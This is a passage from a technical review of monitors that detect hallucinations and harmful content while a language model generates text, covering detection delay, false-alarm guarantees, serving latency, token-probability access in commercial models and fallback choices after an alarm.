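Some of the low recall comes from the scoring method. Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, as De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. This explains why the CUSUM detector's recall rose from 19 to 32 percent when Itkin tightened the limit from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 200. The higher threshold would normally catch fewer errors, but here it also prevented early alarms that would have counted as misses.

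The same rule makes recall hard to interpret without a comparison with random alarms, which Itkin does not provide. Suppose a response has 120 tokens, the error begins at token 61, and a detector raises an alarm at each token with a probability of 1 percent, regardless of the text. It has a 55 percent chance of raising no alarm before the error and then a 45 percent chance of raising one before the response ends, so it "catches" the error 25 percent of the time, after an average of 26 tokens. The linear detector's results are not much better. The recurrent detector's recall is also similar, but its much shorter delay suggests that it does respond to errors.

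### Why the gap to the bound is hard to close

The best delay in the table is still about nine times Lorden's bound. Itkin traced the 19.3-token difference between the slowest and fastest detectors to three sources. A nonlinear score accounted for 12.9 tokens, and adding up evidence with CUSUM accounted for 4.5. He attributed the other 1.9 to the recurrent detector's use of earlier text, but that difference could be due to chance. A simple CUSUM that assumed normally distributed measurements had a delay of about 41 tokens, so adding up evidence helps little when the evidence is poor.

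The main problem is that each detector reduces 33 measurements to one score, and much of the information is lost. Itkin estimates the evidence per token that survives with this formula:

evidence rate ≈ 2m² / σ²

Here m is half the difference between the average scores of wrong and correct tokens, and σ is the standard deviation among correct tokens. For the recurrent detector, m is 0.82 and σ is 1.25, which gives a rate of 0.86 units per token. The directly measured rate was 0.78, compared with 3.5 for the full set of measurements. At 0.78 units per token, collecting 4.6 units takes 5.9 tokens. The actual delay was longer, at 11.5 tokens, because the formula assumes independent scores, while the real ones are strongly correlated from token to token.

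Recalibration adjusts scores to match observed error rates, so that, for example, 30 percent of tokens with a score of 0.3 are wrong. It can't close the gap, because doubling every score doubles both m and σ and leaves the evidence rate unchanged. The threshold also doubles, so the alarm goes off at the same token. A more flexible method, which stretches some parts of the scale more than others, raised the evidence rate only from 0.78 to 0.87.

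Itkin also had the model write five more responses to each prompt and measured how much they contradicted the original, but this made the detector neither faster nor more accurate. Detection is difficult partly because the measurements for wrong and correct tokens differ more in spread than in average. A score that mainly tracks averages therefore can't use most of the 3.5 units, and detectors of this kind probably can't reach the 1.3-token bound.

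The study has one author and uses one collection of responses, written by models from 2023. It considers only the first error in each response. It also treats all wrong tokens alike, although Snel and Oh found that the first one stands out much more than the rest, so later tokens may add less evidence than the theory assumes. The most important limit is that the detectors do not use hidden states, which Itkin names as a possible source of better evidence. Itkin presents leaving them out as an advantage with closed commercial models, but the detectors still use token probabilities, which many providers withhold.

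### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

A team can avoid the problem of converting per-token rates by setting the threshold on whole responses:

1. Run the finished monitor on labelled responses that nobody used to train it.
2. For each correct response, record the highest score at any token. The response causes a false alarm only if this maximum is above the threshold.
3. Choose the threshold so that the desired share of these maxima, such as 5 percent, lies above it.
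4. Keep the threshold fixed and measure false alarms, recall and delay on a separate set of responses.

The maximum already reflects the length of the response and any clustering of flags, so there is no need to assume that tokens are independent.

De Negri and colleagues used this method to predict when three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters would start repeating themselves endlessly. Endless repetition is easier to recognise than a hallucination, but it also begins at a specific token. When they set a 5 percent limit on false alarms using one group of responses, the false-alarm rates on new responses to similar prompts were 4.5 to 5.6 percent.

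Their results also show that AUROC can be a poor guide to how early a detector gives warning. On one model, two probes had AUROCs of 0.9994 and 0.9991, but at the same false-alarm limit, one flagged 19 percent of the 256 tokens before the repetition began and the other flagged 52 percent. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the maximum length scored 0.9990, although it could never give advance warning.

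*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, recommends choosing the balance between misses and false alarms by how serious each is in a given service. Suppose a missed error is five times as bad as a false alarm. In the table for an AUROC of 0.87, a 5 percent false-alarm rate is then as bad as 45 + 5 × 52 = 305 false alarms, a 10 percent rate as bad as 280, and a 20 percent rate as bad as 295, so 10 percent is the best of these. If both mistakes are equally bad, the 1 percent rate is the best in the table, even though it misses 77 of the 100 errors.

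Few hallucination studies fix a limit on false alarms and report recall for a detector that runs during generation. Darshan and colleagues did so for the diffusion model LLaDA, which took 128 steps per answer. They allowed false alarms on up to 30 percent of correct answers over the whole generation. The detector caught 66 percent of errors on TriviaQA, 69 percent on HotpotQA and 88 percent on PopQA, with the median alarm at steps 28, 24 and 8, respectively. The researchers warn that a 30 percent limit needs checking against the harm from unnecessary warnings. The detector also needs several generations per question, which takes more computation.

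### Guarantees about the false-alarm rate

A threshold that flags 5 percent of the held-out correct responses may flag more in use, because the held-out set is only a sample. Conformal methods correct for this. They rely on exchangeability, the assumption that a new correct response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the held-out ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The first keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over the held-out sets a team might have drawn. The second keeps it within the limit for a chosen share of those sets, such as 95 percent.

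The difference is considerable for small samples. This table is for 100 correct held-out responses, a limit of 5 percent and no tied scores. Its figures for the second guarantee come from an exact binomial calculation.

| Rule | Held-out responses allowed above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
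| Guaranteed on average | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Guaranteed with 95% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

Under the average guarantee, a team still has a 44 percent chance of getting a monitor that exceeds the limit. The stronger guarantee largely removes that risk but requires a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more errors. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.87, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 to 2 percent reduces recall from 48 to 32 percent under the normal assumption.

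The stronger guarantee also requires a minimum number of correct responses as examples. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α), where n is the number of correct responses, α is the false-alarm limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. At 95 percent confidence, a 5 percent limit requires 59 correct responses and a 1 percent limit requires 299. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

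Several groups have applied such guarantees to language models. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several hallucination scores and limits false alarms using a set of prompts that did not produce hallucinations. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses a conformal threshold for tasks such as sorting phishing emails from safe ones. The threshold kept false alarms within a 1 percent limit on data like that used to set it. Ordinary calibration methods missed the target by 1.2 percentage points on average.

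A team can also guarantee recall by using responses already known to be wrong to set the threshold. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) does this with about 600 hallucinated responses per dataset, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does it for short factual answers. A recall guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 would have to flag 52 percent of right answers to catch 95 percent of wrong ones.

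### Guarantees that hold at every step

Another approach treats the whole sequence of scores as evidence. Sadhuka and colleagues compute the ratio

M = p(scores so far | the answer will be wrong) / p(scores so far | the answer will be right)

and update it after every step. If the answer will be right, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the response is. For a 5 percent limit, the alarm threshold is therefore 20. The logic is the same as for a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets, and whose chance of ever having 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call a quantity with this property an e-process.

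CUSUM restarts from zero so that it can detect an error that has just begun, and it controls the average time between false alarms. M never restarts, and its guarantee covers the whole response.

The guarantee requires exact probabilities, but in practice a team has to estimate them. Schirmer and colleagues found that this version exceeded its limits of 5 and 10 percent when it monitored Mistral 7B on maths problems. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore replace the 1/α threshold with one based on the highest value of M in each correct held-out run. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee even if the estimates of M are poor.

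They compared this with a simpler monitor that applies the same kind of threshold directly to scores from a verifier, a separate model that rates each step of an answer. On HotpotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40 percent, their method caught 78 percent of failed runs and the simpler one caught 36 percent. But their method also flagged 31 percent of successful runs, compared with 12 percent for the simpler one, so part of its advantage came from using more of the permitted false alarms.

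Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from sequential methods. In their maths tests, a single threshold on the verifier's scores performed about as well and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. However, they averaged the delay only over the errors each monitor caught, which favours a monitor that misses errors that are slow to detect.

The choice of score made a bigger difference than the method of setting the threshold. With a false-alarm limit of about 30 percent, monitors that used the external verifier caught more than 90 percent of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. Running a verifier at every step takes much more computation, but no method of setting the threshold made up for the weaker score.

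Some guarantees don't limit the rate of wrong answers. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a rule for deciding when a model has reasoned long enough. The rule needs no labelled examples, but it limits only the chance of reacting to a trend in the signal when there is none. A real trend can still accompany a wrong answer, so the paper recommends adding a calibration step when the error rate has to stay below a limit. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) limits the chance of stopping before a measure of accumulated information is high enough, which doesn't show that the answer is true.

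### Changes after launch

Thresholds set on held-out data rely on the assumption that future responses will resemble the held-out ones. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that this assumption is hard to justify for a live service, because users adapt to earlier answers, the documents it retrieves change, and developers update the model.

Applying a threshold to a different kind of problem can greatly increase the risk of missing errors. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a way to decide how much of a model's reasoning to accept, with a 5 percent limit on the risk of accepting a part that contains an error. When the researchers set the threshold on arithmetic problems and applied it to the word problems in GSM8K, the risk rose to 14.8 percent. When they set it on GSM8K and applied it to the arithmetic problems,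 the risk stayed close to the limit, but without any guarantee.

A monitor can also become less useful even as its false-alarm rate falls. When De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from new sources, the false-alarm rate fell below 1 percent. But for Llama, the simplest probe gave advance warning of 20 percent of the failures it detected, down from 59 percent.

A service can watch for such changes without new labels by comparing incoming scores with those from the held-out set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a sequential method for this and reports a measured false alarm rate of at most 1 percent on unchanged data, but doesn't prove that limit. A change in the scores could mean that the model is making more errors or just that users are asking different questions. Finding out which requires newly labelled responses,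 and Xie says the team may have to suspend the old guarantees until it has rebuilt them for the new conditions.

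## Fitting the monitor into a live service

The threshold determines how many answers the monitor flags. The operator also has to decide what users see while the monitor is working and what they get after an alarm. These choices usually affect waiting time much more than the monitor's speed does.

### Where the waiting time comes from

The wait has four parts:

- The time to first token covers queueing and processing the prompt. A probe on the prompt adds almost nothing to it.
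- The time per token sets the price of reading further. At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds.
- The detector's own computation matters if it takes longer than a token, as with the 111-millisecond probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed.
- The fallback is whatever the service does after an alarm, such as searching for documents and answering again.

If the service holds the text back until the detector reaches a verdict, the average added wait is

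k·t + c + q·F

Here k is the number of tokens the detector reads, t is the time per token, c is the detector's computation, q is the share of answers it flags, and F is the time until the fallback's first word appears. If the service shows the text immediately, only the users whose answers are flagged have to wait, and the average is

q·(k·t + c + F)

### Five designs

1. Check the prompt before answering. A probe scores the prompt, and the model starts writing only if the risk is low. The user sees either a normal answer or a pause followed by the fallback's answer.
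2. Hold back the first k tokens. The model starts writing, but the service shows nothing until the detector has read the opening. The user sees a slightly late start. The end of the answer arrives on time, because the model keeps writing during the check.
3. Stream and interrupt. The service shows each token immediately while the detector reads along. After an alarm, the user sees the text stop partway through and a new answer replace it.
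4. Stream and retract. The service shows the whole answer as the model writes it and checks it at the end. After an alarm, the user sees a complete answer disappear or acquire a warning.
5. Check the finished answer. The service shows nothing until the model has finished and the detector has read everything. The user waits longest but never sees an answer that the detector flagged.

### A worked example

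Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, at 50 tokens a second, so each answer takes four seconds. The fallback takes six seconds to show its first word. The model gets 100 of the answers wrong. An early check catches 37 of these and a full check catches 48, roughly what AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.87 give at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. At that rate, each check also flags 45 of the 900 right answers.

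The early check therefore raises 82 alarms and the full check 93. In the table, the second and third designs read ten tokens. The delay is measured up to the first word of the answer that the user keeps. It excludes the time to first token, which is the same for every design, and the detector's computation time, which can be a few milliseconds.

| Design | Average delay | Tokens saved | Errors let through | Answers withdrawn after display |
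|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the prompt | 0.49 s | 16,400 | 63 | 0 |
| Hold back ten tokens | 0.69 s | 15,580 | 63 | 0 |
| Stream and interrupt | 0.51 s | 15,580 | 63 | 82, after ten tokens |
| Stream and retract | 0.93 s | 0 | 52 | 93, after 200 tokens |
| Check the finished answer | 4.56 s | 0 | 52 | 0 |

In this example, holding back ten tokens is worse than checking the prompt because it takes longer and catches the same errors. It would be worth doing only if those tokens improved detection, and the gain from reading the answer is often small. The tokens saved are only about 8 percent of the 200,000 the model would otherwise write. If the fallback writes 200 tokens of its own, nothing is saved.

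Checking the finished answer instead of the prompt catches 11 more errors but adds about 4,070 seconds of waiting over the 1,000 answers, or roughly six minutes per additional error. The extra wait would be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for trivia.

The full check adds less waiting when answers are shorter. For a 41-token response, the median for conversation in the Azure logs, the wait per additional error would fall to about 80 seconds if the detectors were equally accurate. The wait also falls when the answer goes to a program that can't act until the answer is complete. Holding the text back then adds no delay, and only the flagged answers take longer, which works out at about 40 seconds per additional error.

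Stream and retract takes the same 40 seconds, but users may read a wrong answer before it disappears. The risk depends on how fast they read. A user who reads about 6 tokens a second has reached only token 24 when the model finishes after four seconds, so the service can usually remove an error in the second half of the answer before the user reads it. Retraction would come too late for an error in the first sentence, or for a user who skips to the end.

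Services can also combine holding back text with interrupting the answer. If the display always runs 12 tokens behind the model, the user waits an extra quarter of a second at the start, and the detector has 12 tokens to react to an error anywhere in the answer. Itkin's fastest detector took an average of 11.5 tokens to flag the errors it caught, so this buffer would hide some errors completely and others only in part.

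### Sending only risky answers to the slow check

A cascade uses a quick early score to choose which answers get the slow check. In the example, suppose the early score is computed from the prompt and has an AUROC of 0.82. The service sets a loose threshold that sends 20 percent of the right answers and 67 of the 100 wrong ones to the slow check. These 247 answers wait for the check, while the other 753, including 33 wrong ones, start immediately without it.

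If the slow check keeps its old threshold and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the early score, it catches 48 percent of the 67 errors, or 32, which is fewer than the early check caught alone. But it raises only 9 false alarms, because only 180 right answers reach it. The team can therefore lower the second threshold until false alarms reach 45 again, and the cascade then catches about 55 errors. The average delay is 1.6 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for checking every answer.

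The figure of 55 is optimistic, because two detectors examining the same question tend to miss the same confident errors. If the slow score already contains all the information in the early score, the cascade can't catch more than the 48 errors that the full check catches on its own. The time saved is much more certain than the improvement in detection. The team has to set the second threshold on answers that passed through the first stage.

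*Grounding Probes* tested a different kind of routing, in which a fast detector scored every answer and a slower probe replaced that score when the fast detector was uncertain. The AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029, but F1 at the best threshold fell by 0.026 to 0.042. The final scores came from two detectors with different scales, and no single threshold suited both. Averaging the two scores worked better, raising the AUROC from 0.864 to as much as 0.924, but it requires running both detectors on every answer.

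A cascade can also reduce false alarms. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies one to guards that block harmful text during generation. These guards can react to a word such as "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses, because the rest of the sentence has not been generated yet. When the fast guard flags a token, a slower check predicts how the text will continue and reasons about it. The system blocks the answer only if the slower check also finds it harmful.

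On four test sets of sensitive but harmless requests, this second check cut wrong blocks from 28.7 to 7.2 percent. It runs while the model keeps writing and can use up to 1,024 tokens of its own, so a justified block may take effect well after the first alarm. A service would need a buffer to keep the user from seeing what the model writes in between.

### Measured overheads

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five probes on 50 answers from Llama 2 7B. Generation took 4.33 seconds per answer on average, and the probes added 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, at most 0.16 percent of the generation time. On a separate test of 5,000 answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.858.

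Salehmohamed and colleagues ran each probe once, on up to 96 tokens of a finished answer, and did not test interrupting an answer. A live monitor might run a probe after every token. For a 96-token answer, the slowest probe would then take 0.64 seconds in total, or 15 percent of the 4.33-second generation time. That generation time includes extracting hidden states from all 32 layers, about 24 megabytes per answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the model would have been without a monitor.

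A detector designed for live use can avoid repeated work by updating a running summary. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one that detects when a reasoning model has already reached the right answer and is only repeating itself. It has 0.07 to 0.25 percent as many parameters as the model it monitors, and it added less than 0.5 percent to the time of each generation step on the two models they timed.

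After an alarm, their system goes back to the end of a sentence or line, discards the text after that point and asks the model for its final answer. Total latency fell by 20 to 70 percent. A hallucination monitor can't be expected to save as much time, because stopping a model that is repeating itself leaves a usable answer, while a model that has gone wrong still needs to produce a new one. The result does show that a service can read hidden states at every token without noticeably slowing the model.

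### HaluGate

HaluGate, from the open-source vLLM project for running language models, checks answers against data the model looked up. In the example from vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a lookup tool correctly reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model replies that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

Before any check of the answer, a small classifier reads the prompt and decides whether it asks for facts. A request for a poem doesn't need checking, and a detector might flag the poem's inventions as unsupported. The classifier was 96.4 percent accurate on validation data. What happens next depends on its result and on whether the model used a tool:

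| Request | What HaluGate does | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Not factual | lets the answer through | about 12 ms |
| Factual, no tool result | labels the answer as unverified | about 12 ms |
| Factual, with a tool result | checks the answer against the result | 76–162 ms |

In the last case, one model marks unsupported tokens. Another then compares each marked passage with the tool result and removes the flag if the result supports the passage. The first model has an F1 of only 59 percent and misses nearly half of the hallucinated tokens. The second model can't recover those misses because it checks only the marked passages.

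The operator chooses what HaluGate does after an alarm. It can attach a machine-readable warning for other software, put a warning in the answer, block the answer, or only record the event. The operator can therefore treat a direct contradiction more strictly than a claim the source doesn't mention.

vLLM calls the 76 to 162 milliseconds negligible beside generation times of 5 to 30 seconds. That is fair for an application that waits for complete answers. In a chat that displays text as it appears, the service would have to hold back the whole answer or retract it later, because HaluGate checks finished text. Long sources also slow it down. Checking against 16,000 tokens of context takes about 365 milliseconds.

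Screening prompts also probably saves less time than vLLM reports. Its post gives an efficiency gain of 72.2 percent when about 35 percent of queries are not factual. If screening takes 12 milliseconds for every query and 65 percent then go through a 125-millisecond check, the average time per query falls from 125 to 93 milliseconds, or about 25 percent.

### Which commercial models supply token probabilities

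First-token confidence requires the probabilities of several candidate tokens, and the newest commercial models mostly don't supply them. Google made these probabilities available for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). A developer later asked about newer models on Google's forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) and was told that 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

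Another developer wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two preview models had worked until that day and then failed. A monitor built on these probabilities could therefore stop working overnight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but the documentation for Pydantic's Python library for calling such models lists the feature only for Vertex AI requests that don't stream. A service can therefore use it to check a finished answer, but not to stop an answer partway through.

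OpenAI's restrictions on token probabilities depend on whether reasoning is on. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, reasoning models don't support token probabilities. Users there got them from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, though not reliably. In one survey, GPT-5.1 returned five candidates, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token, and requests for more failed. A later post reports 20 candidates from GPT-5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got no probabilities when the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

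Reasoning often can't be turned off in the newest OpenAI models. The lowest setting is "low" for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*. GPT-6.1 Terra does accept "none", according to OpenAI's model guide.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | never available, according to Hsiao |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | available, but not while streaming |
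| Gemini 3.X | withdrawn |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | available with reasoning off, with varying numbers of candidates |
| GPT-6 Astra | probably unavailable, since reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | probably unavailable, for the same reason |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | possible with reasoning off, but unconfirmed |

There is some direct evidence that Astra doesn't provide token probabilities, because EvoLink, which resells access to the model, lists them among the removed parameters. A team that runs an open model itself doesn't have these problems.

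### Reading a closed model's answer with a second model

*Grounding Probes* describes a way to use hidden states when the model that wrote the answer is closed. An open model, called the observer, reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer, without generating any text. A linear probe averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and estimates whether the documents support the answer.

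Observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, and each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer was supported gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, although the researchers tried just one wording. Leaving a particular model's answers out of the probes' training data lowered AUROC on that model's answers by at most about 0.02.

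These scores pool answers from six models with very different error rates, which makes the answers easier to rank. For the largest observer, the AUROC averaged 0.857 when computed separately for each model, and it was 0.811 on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made unsupported claims in about 10 percent of their answers. For these two models, the probe's F1 at the default threshold was only about 0.40, so a service would have to set its own threshold.

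The observer provides no useful early warning. Its hidden state at the last token before the answer gave an AUROC of only 0.52. A probe inside the model writing the answer can use information in that model's hidden states, but the observer lacks that information and has no answer text to judge yet. A service that uses a closed model can therefore check finished answers fairly well but loses most of the signals that make prompt-only and first-token detection possible.

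### Monitors for harmful content

Monitors that look for harmful content already work on partial text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on 29,000 responses with a label for every word. It stops the model after a set number of tokens look harmful. It detected half of the harmful responses within the first 10 percent of their tokens and more than 80 percent within the first 30 percent. On average, it flagged a response after processing 18 percent of it. It still has to process harmless responses to the end.

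The largest version caught 97 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless ones. A hallucination detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches only about half of errors, even at twice that false-alarm rate.

Training on partial text made a large difference. When Li, Sheng and colleagues took a detector trained on complete responses and ran it after every token, it flagged 37 percent of harmless responses, compared with 7 percent when it read them whole. Requiring more flagged tokens before stopping the response also reduces false alarms. As the requirement rose from one token to ten, precision increased from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

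Guards that cover many languages and types of harm are less accurate. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares streaming guards, which judge each token, with versions that read the whole response. The 4-billion-parameter streaming guard averaged an F1 of 81.8 percent on English responses, against 83.7 percent for the full-response version. The streaming guard raises an alarm only when two neighbouring tokens look unsafe. In about 86 percent of 813 responses, the first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harmful content.

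Zhao and colleagues also used the guard in a system that keeps a buffer of 40 tokens and, after an alarm, goes back and tries again up to five times. The system added an average delay of 70 tokens for ordinary answers and 101 when the model reasoned first, or 1.4 and 2 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent for ordinary answers.

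A hallucination monitor needs evaluation rules like those used for safety guards. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as flagged if the guard raises an alarm at any point, so a longer response has more chances to be wrongly flagged, as it would for users. *Kelp* (2025) introduces a test set whose responses come from the model the guard protects, and it includes harmless prompts to measure how often the guard blocks responses wrongly.

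A monitor can often detect harmful content earlier than a factual error because the prompt helps predict it. In the data of Li, Sheng and colleagues, 99 percent of harmful responses answered a harmful prompt, compared with 37 percent of harmless responses. A detector that only recognised harmful prompts would have an AUROC of 0.81 before reading any of the response. Harmful content also fills much of a response, with about a third of the words in that dataset's harmful responses labelled harmful. A false date may be a single token in a page of correct text, and nothing in the question "When did the tower open?" shows that the answer will be wrong.

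Harm can also become clear later in a response than a factual error does. A wrong name in a short answer is wrong as soon as the model writes it, but a response may open with a warning before giving dangerous advice, or contain sentences that are harmful only when read together.

The two kinds of monitor also need different information. A guard can usually recognise violent or abusive text from the words alone. To recognise a false date, a hallucination detector needs the true date, a source to check it against, or a sign that the model is uncertain. Entropy is little help in detecting harmful content, because a model can generate such content with very low entropy. Even if reading 18 percent of a response is enough to detect harm, it may not be enough to detect a hallucination.

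### What to do after an alarm

In the worked example, 45 of the early check's 82 alarms interrupt a right answer. Those users wait six seconds and may get a worse answer than the one the service discarded. If they had already seen the right answer, its removal may also lead them to distrust it. A false alarm does more harm when the model controls other software, because stopping partway through a series of actions can leave a job half done. Checking before each action avoids this but delays every action.

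Whether an alarm helps depends on how often the fallback is right on the flagged questions. The table shows the outcome for all 1,000 questions.

| Response to the 82 alarms | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Abstain | 855 | 63 | 82 |
| Use a fallback that is right 50% of the time | 896 | 104 | 0 |
| Use a fallback that is right 80% of the time | 921 | 79 | 0 |

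The model's original answers to these 82 questions were right 55 percent of the time, so a fallback has to beat that figure to increase the number of right answers. Because a detector tends to flag difficult questions, a fallback that is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary questions may do much worse on the flagged ones.

Abstaining takes no extra time and is the only option in the table that can't introduce a new error. It suits services in which a wrong answer does much more damage than a missing one. But with current detectors, the service withholds more right answers (45) than wrong ones (37). A warning next to the answer lets the user see every answer, but the user then has to find out which warnings are correct.

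Restarting the same model is the weakest choice for a factual error, because the model often gives the same answer again. Restarting makes more sense for harmful content, where any safe response will do.

Retrieving sources gives the model new information and gives the service something to check the second answer against, which HaluGate and the grounding probes need. It is a good choice for names, dates and recent events, but it won't fix an arithmetic mistake. Searching also takes time, and an irrelevant document can mislead the model.

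A stronger model is the better fallback for reasoning and mathematics, where the difficulty is often not a missing fact. It is best to choose between the models before the first one writes anything, as in Lugoloobi and colleagues' maths experiments, because the service then generates only one answer. But if the stronger model misses the same obscure facts, the user waits longer for another wrong answer, so a team should measure each fallback on the questions its monitor flags.
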